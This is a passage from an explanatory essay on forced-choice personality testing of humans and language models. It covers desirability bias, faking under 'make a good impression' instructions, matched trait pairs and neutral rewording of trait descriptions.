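Suppose Ana is one unit above average in both diligence and friendliness, and Ben is one unit below average in both. When asked to choose between "I am hard-working" and "I am friendly", each is equally likely to pick either one, because neither statement fits them better. Their answers therefore can't be used to distinguish Ana from Ben, however many pairs like this the test contains.

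The second statement could instead be "I often snap at people", which is reverse-keyed, or negatively keyed, for friendliness. "I am hard-working" fits Ana well and the new statement fits her badly, so the two units add up and she would pick "hard-working" 88% of the time. Ben would pick it only 12% of the time. A pair with one positively keyed and one negatively keyed statement can therefore measure a person's overall level, which the original pair could not.

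The new pair is also easy to fake. If "I am hard-working" has a desirability rating of 8, "I often snap at people" has a rating of 3, and b is 0.6, the difference in ratings adds 3 to the log-odds of picking "I am hard-working". Ana now picks it 99.3% of the time and Ben 73%, so Ben looks diligent although his disposition hasn't changed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off by building four versions of a questionnaire from the same 60 statements. The statements came from a short form of HEXACO, which measures six traits. Each version had 20 sets of three statements, and participants chose which statement in each set described them most and which described them least. They also rated all 60 statements separately on a Likert scale.

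The first round produced 2,147 usable responses from people told to answer honestly. Three months later, the researchers invited the participants back for the dream-job exercise, and 1,177 responded.

| Version | Mixed sets out of 20 | Average desirability gap within a set (ratings from 1 to 5) | Faking effect (standard deviations) | Correlation with Likert scores when honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
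| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Likert | – | – | 0.47 | – |

A mixed set contains both positively and negatively keyed statements. The gap is the difference in desirability between the set's most and least desirable statements. The faking effects and correlations are averages across the six traits, corrected for measurement error.

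Version 4 was easier to fake than the Likert questionnaire. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a desirable statement may stand out more next to an undesirable one. Forced choice can therefore make faking easier if the statements are badly matched on desirability. Trait-choice tests that draw their pairs at random run this risk.

Version 1 was the hardest to fake but also the worst at measuring the traits. For example, emotionality and honesty-humility were almost unrelated in the Likert scores (a correlation of 0.06) but correlated at 0.36 in version 1. Its scores also had quite different links to other measures, such as wages and behaviour at work.

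The middle versions did better overall. Version 2 had only three more mixed sets than version 1, but its correlation with the Likert scores was much higher. Version 3 had a far larger desirability gap than version 2 but was hardly any easier to fake. So the average gap isn't a reliable guide to how easy a test is to fake, and the particular statements in each set probably matter too. With only four versions, it's hard to say how much of the difference between them comes from matching.

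Comparisons with Likert scores may also exaggerate how much matching weakens a test's predictions. The Likert questionnaire explained 23.7% of the variance in outcomes that participants reported on other rating scales, compared with 14.4% for version 1 and 20.9% for version 4. For more objective outcomes, such as education and wages, the figures were 8.5%, 7.2% and 9.5%, so the Likert questionnaire no longer led version 4. One likely reason is that people who tend to agree with statements, or to avoid the ends of a scale, do so on both the Likert questionnaire and the outcome scales, which makes the two sets of answers look more closely related.

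The same habits can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. The Likert scores had an average reliability of 0.84, compared with about 0.7 for the forced-choice versions. Correcting the Likert scores for three such habits lowered their reliability to 0.70.

Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend that no more than about 30% of the sets be mixed. They suggest that mixed sets combine moderately desirable statements with moderately undesirable ones and avoid the extremes. For example, "I am hard-working" could appear with "I sometimes lose patience" instead of "I often snap at people".

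### Relative scores and latent traits

The simplest way to score a forced-choice test is to count how often a person chooses each trait. In Edwards's schedule, each of the 210 pairs gives one point to one of two needs, so everyone's 15 scores add up to 210. Someone with 15 strong needs can get the same scores as someone with 15 weak ones. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning they compare a person's traits with one another, not with other people's.

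Latent-trait scoring is meant to recover the absolute levels. The model that Li, Zhang and colleagues used treats each choice as a comparison between two unobserved values, one for each statement. Each value depends on the person's trait level, on how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and on chance. The model estimates the trait levels that best explain all the person's answers. It works best when some sets contain statements keyed in opposite directions, because statements all keyed in the same direction give little information about a person's overall level.

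In *It's All Relative*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that the more relative a test's scores were, the less their averages shifted when people faked, but the less well they measured the intended traits. For conscientiousness, however, Martínez and Salgado seem to report a larger shift in the more relative tests. Scores rose by 1.27 standard deviations in fully ipsative tests, but by only 0.49 in quasi-ipsative ones, where the total can vary from person to person.

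Both findings could be right. When the total score is fixed, an applicant can't raise the average across all traits, but can raise the conscientiousness score a great deal by giving up points on traits the employer doesn't care about.

The Elo scores in a trait-choice test are relative too. If training made a model more patient, more honest and more curious by the same amount, the order of those three traits would not change. The tester would need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, to see that all three had increased.

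### When the respondent is a language model

The evidence on human faking mostly comes from comparing people who have something to gain, such as job applicants, with people who don't. A language model taking a trait-choice test isn't applying for a job. If it favours desirable words, that tendency probably comes from training and could affect its answers even when the prompt tells it to be honest. The effect sizes from human studies therefore can't predict how much matching the traits on desirability would help with a model. Matching could still work, because it removes the difference in desirability whatever causes the model's preference, but only if the raters' judgments of desirability reflect what the model favours.

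Human tests also assume that the same person will be answering next time. In the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, people's honest scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.81, after correction for measurement error, with their scores when faking three months later. A model has no comparable continuity between conversations unless the developer provides it, and a new system prompt can change how it answers. Edwards's repeated pairs would also be a weak check, because a model set to give its most likely answer every time would normally answer an identical prompt the same way, even if it was just picking whichever option was labelled "Choice 1".

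Latent-trait scoring is difficult to apply to language models because it needs answers from many respondents. Li, Zhang and colleagues used answers from about 2,000 people to estimate how strongly each statement reflects a trait. Far fewer language models are available, and many of them learned from similar data. Running one model 2,000 times would only give 2,000 sets of answers from one respondent. Reusing the estimates from people would mean assuming that "I am hard-working" is as closely tied to diligence in a model as it is in a person.

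When two options sound equally good, psychologists expect people to rely on what they know about themselves. This is perhaps the most doubtful assumption to apply to a model, which may have little self-knowledge and might instead choose the more common word or the one that better suits the user's request.

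## What happens when language models choose between equally desirable options?

Two studies have given language models forced-choice questionnaires whose options were short statements matched on desirability. Their methods can be adapted to single trait names.

Li and colleagues sorted 120 statements, 24 for each of the Big Five traits, into blocks of three by hand. The statements in each block covered three different traits and had desirability ratings within two points of each other on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers made five versions of the test, each grouping the same statements differently. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B) ranked the statements in each block by how similar they were to the model's nature as an AI.

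A trait gained a point when the model ranked its statement first and lost a point when the model ranked it last. Reverse-keyed statements were scored the opposite way. The models saw every block in all six possible orders, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The six orders also show how consistent a model is. For any two statements in a block, the researchers counted how often the model ranked the same one higher. The average was 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.78 for GLM-4-9B. A model that ranked at random would score about 0.66, because in six tries one statement is usually ranked higher more often than the other by chance. GLM-4-9B was closer to random than to perfectly consistent. But high consistency doesn't rule out a bias towards desirable statements, since a model that always chose the better-sounding one would score 1.

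In both the forced-choice and the Likert format, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, in the middle on openness, and low on neuroticism and extraversion. The formats differed in three ways:

- On the Likert questionnaire, conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost level. In the forced-choice test, conscientiousness was clearly ahead in most models.
- Extraversion was low to moderate on the Likert questionnaire and much lower in the forced-choice test.
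- GPT-3.5 had an unusual profile on the Likert questionnaire, but resembled the other models in the forced-choice test.

Li and colleagues think the lower extraversion scores are closer to what the models are like, since a language model has no need for parties or friends. But the scoring could also explain the drop. A trait with middling Likert ratings will keep losing points if the model has to rank it against traits it rates higher. The gap between conscientiousness and agreeableness could have widened for the same reason. Li and colleagues didn't instruct the models to make a good impression, so their results can't show whether matching reduced the effect of desirability.

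The statements were also only loosely matched for desirability. A gap of two points on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9. If b, the pull of desirability per rating point, is 0.6, a gap that large raises the chance of choosing the more desirable statement from 50% to 74%, which is about the same effect as one unit of disposition.

Statements in the same block differed in desirability by at most two points, and many were probably closer than that. Regrouping the statements also helps, because a statement may be the most desirable in one block and the least desirable in another. However, the most desirable statement in the questionnaire can never be grouped with a more desirable one. If conscientious statements tended to be slightly more desirable than the agreeable ones in the same blocks, that could explain part of the gap between the two traits.

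### Thirty closely matched pairs

Okada and colleagues matched their statements much more closely, using an optimisation program to choose 30 pairs from a pool of 98. The program first minimised the largest desirability gap within a pair, then the sum of the squared gaps. Each Big Five trait had to appear 12 times, and each combination of two traits three times. The largest gap was 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average was 0.03. With b at 0.6, even the largest gap would barely affect the choice.

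Some pairs are flattering, such as "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" (both rated 8.07), and others are unflattering, such as "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties" (both rated 1.03). The models answered on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same". Psychologists call this format graded forced choice.

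The researchers invented 50 personas and gave each a known level of every Big Five trait, chosen so that the traits correlated roughly as they do in humans. Each persona's description had one sentence per trait, with words like "extremely" or "a bit" to show the level. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every persona. The models answered in both the Likert and the paired format, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

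This produced 900 completed questionnaires in each format, which is how the researchers got enough respondents for latent-trait scoring. In the paired format, the score for each statement is

u = a × θ

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait and a is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For reverse-keyed statements, a is negative. The answer depends on the difference between the two statements:

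log-odds of answering k or higher = (u for the right statement − u for the left statement) / √2 − tₖ

Here k runs from 2 to 7, and tₖ is a threshold that the model estimates separately for each pair. Dividing by √2 keeps the scale comparable with the one for Likert answers.

Suppose "Am the life of the party" is on the left and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" is on the right. A persona has average extraversion and is one unit above average in openness. If a is 1 for both statements, the difference divided by √2 is 0.71. If the threshold for answering 5 or higher is 0, the persona has a 67% chance of leaning towards the statement about fantasy.

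The formula has no term for desirability. If all respondents slightly favour the better-sounding statement in a pair, the thresholds for that pair account for this preference. But the thresholds are the same under both instructions, so if a model favours better-sounding statements more strongly when it tries to impress, its trait scores change.

The researchers measured that change by subtracting each persona's honest score from its good-impression score, then dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always meant a more desirable score.

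Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 results for each format. On the Likert questionnaire, all 45 showed a statistically significant shift in the desirable direction. With matched pairs, only 4 shifts were significant. The models with the largest Likert shifts generally improved the most, but some still shifted noticeably with matched pairs. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

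The other 41 shifts weren't necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a correction for many comparisons, a shift had to be about half a standard deviation to count as significant. Okada and colleagues treat only shifts of up to 0.2 as negligible, and most models' average shifts with matched pairs were between negligible and moderate.

### What the matched pairs miss

A test can also resist faking because it doesn't measure the traits. For example, a model that answered "about the same" to every pair would show no shift in its scores. Okada and colleagues therefore checked how well the honest scores correlated with the trait levels they had assigned to the personas. Matching usually weakened these correlations compared with the Likert questionnaire, but most were still at least 0.5, which the researchers consider acceptable.

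One likely reason is that the Likert questionnaire collected 60 answers from each persona, while the paired version collected only 30. Another is that pairs of equally desirable statements give little information about a person's overall level, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben.

Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of the pairs to combine a positively keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. The final test has 12 such pairs, all of which include a statement about neuroticism. For example, "Respect others" is positively keyed for agreeableness, and "Remain calm under pressure" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism, but both describe the desirable end of their trait. If the researchers had called the trait "emotional stability" instead of "neuroticism", the test would have had no mixed pairs. Pairing desirable ends with each other is hard to avoid when statements are matched on desirability,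 because the desirable end of one trait is rarely as attractive as the undesirable end of another.

The pairs therefore can't easily distinguish a persona that is better than average on all five traits from one that is worse on all five. Trying to make a good impression shifts the Likert scores towards the desirable end of every trait. The small shifts with matched pairs don't show that the models stopped trying to impress, because the format would hide most of a uniform improvement, whether faked or real.

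This also limits how well the test can recover the assigned levels. Given how the personas' traits were correlated, a test that perfectly measured the relative strengths of each persona's traits, but not their overall level, would correlate at about 0.74 on average with the assigned levels. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit. The real test can in principle do slightly better, because some statements reflect their traits more strongly than others.

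The study also differs from a trait-choice test because it assigns the model a profile. A model that has just read that it is extremely organised doesn't need much self-knowledge to agree with "Do things according to a plan". The usual assistant has no assigned profile, so matched pairs might work less well with it. The correlation would also miss a bias that affected every persona equally, such as one that made all 50 personas one unit more agreeable than their descriptions.

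Single words also leave more room for interpretation than statements. "Get chores done right away" describes one habit, while "disciplined" could refer to work, exercise or self-control. A trait-choice test has no "about the same" option, so when neither trait appeals more than the other, the choice has to depend on something else, such as which name comes first.

### How to build matched pairs of trait names

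The same approach could be used with the 144 traits in the test by Maiya and colleagues. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Rate every name for desirability, both in an adult and in an AI assistant, using human raters where possible.
2. Pair names that describe different kinds of behaviour. Most pairs will contain two compliments or two criticisms, because Britz and colleagues found few trait words with neutral ratings. The tester should also avoid words that raters disagree about.
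3. Allow a gap of at most 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 9, for both the adult and the assistant ratings. Each trait should be slightly more desirable than about half of its partners and slightly less desirable than the others, so that the remaining gaps cancel out.
4. Show each pair in both orders equally often.
5. Repeat the test with an instruction to choose whichever trait would make the best impression. This means changing only one phrase in the prompt that Maiya and colleagues used.
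6. Run the test on models whose traits are already known, and check that it identifies them.

If each of the 144 traits appears in 10 pairs, there are 720 pairs. The 25,000 judgments that Maiya and colleagues collected for each ranking would then give about 35 judgments per pair, instead of two or three.

The third step takes the most work. Measuring the difference in desirability between two trait names to within 0.2 points takes about 500 raters if different people rate each name, but fewer if the same people rate both. An easier approach is to start with less accurate ratings, then show the most promising pairs to new raters and ask which name in each pair sounds better.

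The good-impression instruction in step 5 can reveal bad matches that the ratings missed. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two traits when asked which feels most like it, but picks one of them 90% of the time when asked to impress. The two names are probably not equally desirable for that model. The tester should check several models before dropping the pair. A model disposed to be careful may also choose carefulness when asked to impress, so dropping every such pair could remove the dispositions that the test is supposed to measure.

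Step 6 can use the models that Maiya and colleagues have published, which were trained towards 11 personas. The impulsive persona jumps to conclusions and changes the subject on a whim, while the mathematical persona values logic and precision. Given a choice between "methodical" and "excitable", the impulsive model should pick "excitable" more often than the mathematical one does. Neither word appears in either persona's constitution, so the models would have to do more than repeat a word from it.

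The self-descriptions used in later training may still have contained the words, so a cleaner check would use models from the first stage of training. Human readers should also confirm that these models behave differently in ordinary conversations, because training for a trait doesn't guarantee that the model has it.

### Three candidate pairs

*555 Anderson personality trait words* (Wright, 1998) reproduces the likableness ratings that Anderson published in 1968. These ratings cover more than 50 of the 144 traits and are useful for trying out the method, but a real test would need new ratings. *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words* (Chandler, 2018) reports that newer ratings correlated highly with Anderson's overall but differed significantly for a large share of the words.

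The table converts Anderson's ratings to a scale from 1 to 9. The last column shows how often a model with no disposition towards either trait would choose the more likable name if b were 0.6.

| Pair | Ratings | Gap | More likable name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical / cooperative | 7.35 / 7.35 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Methodical / excitable | 5.33 / 5.23 | 0.11 | 52% |
| Bold / cautious | 5.48 / 5.45 | 0.03 | 50% |

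"Ethical" and "cooperative" are equally desirable traits, but the choice between them could matter a lot. An assistant that is more cooperative than ethical may help a user write a fake reference for a landlord. Most requests, however, don't bring the two traits into conflict. If a user asks for a recipe, a helpful answer looks cooperative and gives the judge no reason to call it ethical. Testers should therefore use requests where the ethical and cooperative answers would differ.

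People rated "methodical" and "excitable" about equally likable in 1968, but "methodical" is probably more desirable in an assistant. The pair would therefore probably fail step 3 once the tester added ratings of how desirable each trait is in an assistant. It could still be useful for comparing the impulsive and mathematical models, as long as both favor desirable names equally strongly.

The two traits in a pair should normally describe different kinds of behaviour, because one end of a single trait is usually much more desirable than the other. "Bold" and "cautious" are close to opposites, but neither is much more desirable than the other. When the ratings match, opposites make a better pair than unrelated traits. If being one unit bolder also means being one unit less cautious, the difference in disposition is two units, and the model would choose "bold" 88% of the time instead of 73%.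 The result also shows which end of the trait the model is closer to, whereas a choice between unrelated traits shows only which is stronger. However, in OpenAI's documents "careful" comes ahead of "brave", so this pair also needs assistant ratings.

### Why "honest" and "manipulative" can't be matched

Honesty is one of the traits that testers most want to measure, and its opposite is one of the least likable. Anderson's list doesn't include "manipulative", but it does include "scheming". Converted to a scale from 1 to 9, the list's ratings are 8.4 for "honest", 3.1 for "scheming" and 1.8 for "deceitful". With b at 0.6, a model with no disposition either way would choose "honest" over "scheming" 96% of the time and over "deceitful" 98% of the time.

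A tester could describe manipulation with a more flattering word, such as "persuasive," which converts to 6.0, or "tactful," which converts to 7.6, but these words are more likable because they don't imply deception. A persuasive person may be telling the truth, and a tactful one may only be putting it kindly.

Replacing "honest" with a less flattering word causes a similar problem. "Blunt" (4.8) and "cunning" (4.5) are about 0.3 points apart, so a few more raters and a small change of wording might make their ratings equal. But a model can be honest without being blunt, and it can be cunning in a game of chess without deceiving anyone. Raters also disagreed widely about "cunning", so its average rating is a poor guide to how desirable the trait is.

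The tester could instead compare "honest" with another compliment, such as "kind", which converts to 7.9. The gap of about 0.5 is too large for step 3, but it would raise the chance of choosing "honest" only from 50% to 57%. "Loving" may be a closer match, since Britz and colleagues found that people rate it exactly as pleasant as "honest".

However, a choice between "honest" and "kind" only measures whether a model's disposition towards honesty is stronger than its disposition towards kindness, not whether the model is honest or manipulative. Suppose one model has a disposition of 3 towards honesty and 2 towards kindness, and another has −1 towards honesty and −2 towards kindness. The difference is one unit in both cases, so both models choose "honest" about 78% of the time, including the small effect of the names, even though the second model could be regularly lying to its users.

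The comparison is still useful for learning what a model does when honesty and kindness conflict. If a user shares a bad poem and asks whether it is ready to publish, an honest answer may disappoint them, and a kind one may leave out the worst problems. A model that usually chooses "kind" may be more likely to tell the user what they want to hear. The tester could check this by sending the model the poem without offering any traits and seeing whether it points out the faults.

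## Can a trait be described without praise or blame?

Okada and colleagues made their options equally desirable by pairing statements about different traits, but that method doesn't help a tester who wants to compare "honest" with "manipulative". To compare the two ends of one trait, the tester has to separate what each name describes from the praise or blame it carries. The psychologist Dean Peabody designed a way to do this in 1967.

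### Peabody's four words

Peabody looked for sets of adjectives in which description and evaluation vary independently. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, illustrate the design with four words about risk:

| Conduct | Favourable word | Unfavourable word |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids risk | cautious | timid |
| Takes risks | bold | rash |

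"Cautious" and "timid" describe similar conduct, but only "cautious" is complimentary. "Bold" describes the opposite conduct and is also fairly complimentary. An ordinary personality scale would run from "cautious" to "rash" or from "bold" to "timid", so the conduct and the praise would change together. Another of Peabody's sets, about money, contrasts "thrifty" and "stingy" with "generous" and "extravagant".

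As a hypothetical example, suppose a language model picks "cautious" over "rash" 95% of the time and "bold" over "timid" 80% of the time. In log-odds, these preferences are 2.94 and 1.39. A pull towards flattering names would strengthen both, but a disposition towards caution would strengthen the preference for "cautious" and weaken the one for "bold":

evaluation + description = 2.94

evaluation − description = 1.39

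Solving the two equations gives an evaluation effect of 2.17 and a description effect of 0.78. The model leans towards caution, but how flattering a name is affects its choices almost three times as much as what the name describes.

Four words make six pairs, and the tester has used only two of them. The estimates predict the results for the other four:

| Choice | What differs | Predicted rate |
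|---|---|---|
| Cautious over bold | description | 69% |
| Timid over rash | description | 69% |
| Cautious over timid | evaluation | 90% |
| Bold over rash | evaluation | 90% |

The tester should run these pairs too, because the method gives an answer for any two starting percentages, even if its assumptions are wrong. For example, it assumes that "rash" is as far below "cautious" in desirability as "timid" is below "bold". Suppose instead that "cautious" and "bold" are equally desirable, but "rash" is twice as far below them as "timid" is. The same 95% and 80% would then imply a description effect of only 0.06, or almost no preference for caution. The model would pick "cautious" over "bold" 51% of the time and "timid" over "rash" 82% of the time, instead of 69% for both.

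Small departures from the predictions mean little unless there are many trials. With 200 trials of each of the two original pairs, random error alone could shift the 69% prediction to anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

Later ratings suggest that the four words are unbalanced. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, analysed seven sets of ratings on 57 pairs of opposite adjectives. For 40 of the pairs, they estimated how strongly each reflected general evaluation and two descriptive dimensions, assertiveness and "tight" (self-controlled, thrifty) versus "loose" (impulsive, extravagant). The estimate for evaluation was 0.32 for cautious–rash but only 0.17 for bold–timid, out of a maximum of 1.

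The two pairs also describe somewhat different conduct. Bold–timid was mainly about assertiveness, while cautious–rash was mainly about self-control. Someone can speak boldly in a meeting after weeks of careful preparation, so a model that picks "bold" isn't necessarily disposed to act without thinking.

### Traits without a full set of words

The design needs both a compliment and a criticism for each kind of conduct, and *Social desirability in personality inventories* notes that researchers have had trouble finding both. Peabody's 1967 study left out adjectives about achievement and friendliness, which he added in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences*.

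Peabody and Goldberg found favourable words for the opposites of some traits, such as "modest" and "peaceful" for the opposite of assertiveness and "spontaneous" for the opposite of self-control. They found none for the opposite of friendliness or conscientiousness, so they labelled those unfavourable ends as the absence of the trait.

This limits the design's use with language models, because friendliness and conscientiousness are among the traits developers want in an assistant. A tester could use "fussy" as the unflattering version of "thorough", but carelessness has no obvious flattering name. "Easygoing" comes close, but an easygoing person may still check their work.

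### Removing desirability from the ratings

In 1994, Saucier tried two other ways of separating description from evaluation. In his covariate method, the researcher predicts a person's ratings from the desirability of the adjectives, subtracts the prediction and analyses the remainder. In his neutral method, the researcher uses only fairly neutral adjectives. Saucier found four descriptive factors, or groups of adjectives that tend to go together. Of the two largest, one contrasted talkative people with quiet ones and the other contrasted emotional people with tough ones.

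Saucier and colleagues later applied the covariate method to people's ratings on 435 English adjectives and 430 German ones, and found two similar dimensions in both languages. They also found that Peabody's two dimensions and Saucier's two largest were different ways of dividing up the same range of traits. This is good evidence that trait words have descriptive content that doesn't depend on one method of removing the praise.

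Other people can also recognise this content. In the German data, 361 people described themselves, and an acquaintance described each of them. The two descriptions correlated at 0.56 on average for the non-evaluative scales, 0.52 for Big Five scales and 0.44 for scales that mostly measured evaluation. Correcting for the scales' different reliabilities raised these correlations to 0.86, 0.64 and 0.59, which widened the difference between the non-evaluative scales and the other two, although Saucier and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the corrected figures.

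McCrae and Costa objected in 1983 that removing desirability tends to make ratings worse at predicting other things. Saucier and colleagues report this objection and accept that the procedure removes real information about people. They suggest that non-evaluative scales may work best for traits that are not highly desirable or undesirable, which rules out honesty and manipulation.

Applying the covariate method to a model's 144 trait scores would likewise remove both the effect of how desirable the trait names sound and any real disposition towards desirable traits.

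Saucier and colleagues also built scales from groups of ten adjectives, chosen so that each group's average desirability was about 5 on a scale from 1 to 9. Their adjectives for assertiveness ranged from "confident" to "domineering". A tester could offer a model a group of words like this instead of a single trait name. However, the model might act only on the most flattering word in the group, so the tester would need to check whether its answers were domineering as well as confident.

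### Rewording statements

Questionnaire statements are easier to neutralise than single words because the writer can change the whole sentence. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, tried neutralising statements about the Big Five. The five traits should be independent in theory, but people who score well on one tend to score well on the others. In three questionnaires, one general factor related to social desirability accounted for almost all of this overlap.

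Simple rewording made the statements much less desirable, and they still measured five separate traits. People who scored low on social desirability answered the original and neutral versions in much the same way, while the answers of people who scored high differed considerably more. We would expect this pattern if the rewording mainly removed the temptation to look good.

*Social desirability in personality inventories* reports that even untrained writers can do the rewording. Seventy psychology students each had 15 minutes to rewrite ten statements. The instructions gave this example:

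- **Before:** "Love to help others"
- **After:** "Have a need to help others"

Other students rated the desirability of the new statements, and the researchers selected from those rated clearly less desirable than the originals. They then gave the old and new statements to 127 people. The strongest pattern in the answers explained 27.8% of the variation in the original version and 19.8% in the new one. The average correlation between the five traits fell from 0.27 to 0.09.

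The new scales were less reliable. For example, reliability fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for agreeableness and from 0.70 to 0.52 for openness. Correlations between scores on the old and new scales for each trait ranged from 0.60 to 0.84.

Some of the meaning may also have changed. Someone who enjoys helping but feels no need to would agree with the example statement before the rewording and disagree afterwards. Agreeableness was the only trait whose new statements didn't group together cleanly, and shifts like this could be one reason.

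The rewording doesn't seem to have made such questionnaires much worse at predicting behaviour. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* compared an original questionnaire with a neutral version and found both predicted three sets of behaviours about equally well. The original was more closely related to how desirable the behaviours were. But people rated their own behaviour, so the study can't show whether the neutral version would predict what an observer sees.

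A later study with the same main title, *Social desirability in personality inventories: The nature of the evaluative factor*, did compare self-ratings with peer ratings. Both contained a general evaluative factor, but the two factors didn't correlate. People who described themselves in unusually flattering terms were no more likely than others to be described that way by their peers. This suggests that neutral wording removes a part of people's self-presentation that their acquaintances don't see in them. Bäckström's *The NB5I* has since presented a full Big Five questionnaire of 120 neutral statements.

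Rewording a trait description is not enough to remove social desirability bias if the new wording still praises the trait, at least in language models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* tested paraphrased Big Five statements, in case the models had memorised the originals, and found similar levels of bias. A useful next step would be to give a model original, paraphrased and neutral statements in batches of 1 and 20. If praise caused the shift in GPT-4's scores between those batch sizes, the shift should be much smaller with the neutral statements but about the same with the paraphrases.

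### Three replacements for a trait name

In a trait-choice test, the tester could replace a name such as "stubborn" with a description of behaviour, a definition under an arbitrary label, or a more favourable word:

| Replacement | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavioural description | "Keeps its answer when a user disagrees" |
| Arbitrary label | "Trait K: keeps its answer when a user disagrees" |
| Favourable word | "Steadfast" |

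The behavioural description is close to a dictionary definition, so the model could easily work out the original name and respond to that. To check, the tester can ask the model many times to sum up the description in one word. If it nearly always answers "stubborn", the description probably still implies blame. A mixture of "stubborn" and "steadfast" would suggest that the description is more neutral.

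A neutral description may not mean quite the same thing as the trait name. "Stubborn" implies that the person ought to give way, but a neutral description of stubbornness also fits a model that keeps insisting that 7 × 8 is 56. A model could choose the description because it values accuracy, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it is stubborn.

The arbitrary label removes the associations of the original word, including any advantage it had from being common. The model can still infer the original word from the definition, but the tester can keep the definition the same and change only the label. Suppose a model chooses the behaviour 50% of the time when the label is "Trait K" and 20% of the time when it is "stubborn". The word "stubborn" has lowered the log-odds by 1.39, and the difference can't come from the behaviour described.

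A model may treat an arbitrary label such as "K" as an answer option or choose one letter more often than another, so the tester should swap the letters between definitions. In a long conversation, the model may also fail to connect the letter with its definition. A familiar name can add meaning to a definition as well as praise or blame, so some of the 1.39 could come from what "stubborn" implies about being wrong.

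Substituting a favourable word changes the meaning most. "Steadfast" suggests that someone has a good reason to hold firm, while "stubborn" suggests that they don't. A tester might replace "manipulative" with "skilled at guiding people's decisions". A model that recognises the euphemism may avoid it for the same reason that it avoids "manipulative", but a model that takes the phrase literally may choose it because good teachers and doctors also guide people's decisions. The tester can't tell from the choice alone how the model read the phrase, and so should also ask it which of several sample replies fit the phrase.

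### Can the blame be taken out of "manipulative"?

Honesty is much more closely tied to approval than boldness is. Peabody and Goldberg had 126 students rate one person they liked and one they didn't, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating for honesty, morality and fairness was 7.3 for the liked people and 4.4 for the others. For assertiveness, the averages were 6.4 and 6.7. The students may have liked people for their honesty, but the results still suggest that a neutral word for honesty will be harder to find than one for boldness.

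"Manipulative", for example, is hard to define without blame. "Influences people in ways they don't notice" also fits someone planning a surprise party. "Gets people to do what they otherwise wouldn't" also fits someone making a good argument. Adding "by unfair means" or "by taking advantage of them" makes the definition much more accurate, but only by reintroducing blame.

A neutral definition of "honest" has a similar problem. "Says only what it believes" fits a salesperson who misleads customers with carefully chosen facts. "Never tries to create a false belief" excludes the salesperson, but it also excludes a poker player who bluffs, whom few people would call dishonest. To allow the bluff, the definition might say that honest people don't deceive anyone who is entitled to the truth, but deciding who is entitled to it is a moral judgement.

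Philosophers call words like these "thick". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), thick words such as "kind", "tactful" and "cruel" both evaluate and substantially describe, while thin words such as "good" and "wrong" mainly evaluate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* divides accounts of how evaluation and description combine into reductive and non-reductive ones.

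On a simple reductive view, "manipulative" means a certain kind of conduct plus the judgement that it is bad. Saucier and colleagues start from a similar distinction by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who contrasted calling a strawberry sweet with calling it good. If the reductive view is right, a neutral description of manipulation is possible, though it may be long and nobody may have written it yet.

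Those who reject this view often rely on John McDowell's disentangling argument. An outsider could see which acts a community calls manipulative without understanding what its members object to. McDowell claims that this outsider might be unable to apply the word to new cases, because the acts may have nothing in common except that they deserve the objection. For example, a surprise party and a fraud both involve hidden influence, and it is hard to explain why only the fraud counts as manipulative without saying what is wrong with it.

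Defenders of the reductive view can reply that people often understand evaluations they reject. Someone who thinks chastity is no virtue can still tell who is chaste. The other side can answer that this person does so by imagining the outlook of people who do value chastity. Another possibility is that speakers convey blame by choosing a word like "manipulative", without the blame being part of the word's meaning. In that case, the description could be separated from the blame even if people almost never use the word without disapproval.

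The argument about the outsider is the most persuasive part of the non-reductive case, but it doesn't prove that a neutral description is impossible. Failed definitions may only show that the right one is complicated. A language model that sorts new cases correctly wouldn't settle the question either. It learned the word from people who share the objection, so it may have learned to predict their disapproval.

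A tester can still measure how much a neutral description changes the trait. Suppose people read 100 chatbot replies and call 30 manipulative, while a neutral description fits 45, including 25 of those 30. The description misses 5 replies that people called manipulative and includes 20 that they didn't. A model that chooses this description has not clearly chosen manipulation, so the tester should report a preference for the behaviour described.

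The tester could then revise the description to fit people's judgements better and collect a new desirability rating after each revision. If the fit improves while the rating stays near neutral, the trait can be described without blame, at least for these replies. If every improvement in fit also lowers the rating, blame may be part of what people mean by "manipulative", or the raters may have recognised the word being described.

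## Is a preference for desirable traits a bias or part of the character?

Matched pairs and neutral descriptions are both meant to remove the effect of desirability from a trait-choice test. That makes sense if a model's preference for desirable traits is a measurement bias. But if the preference is part of the model's character, removing it could discard what the tester wanted to measure.

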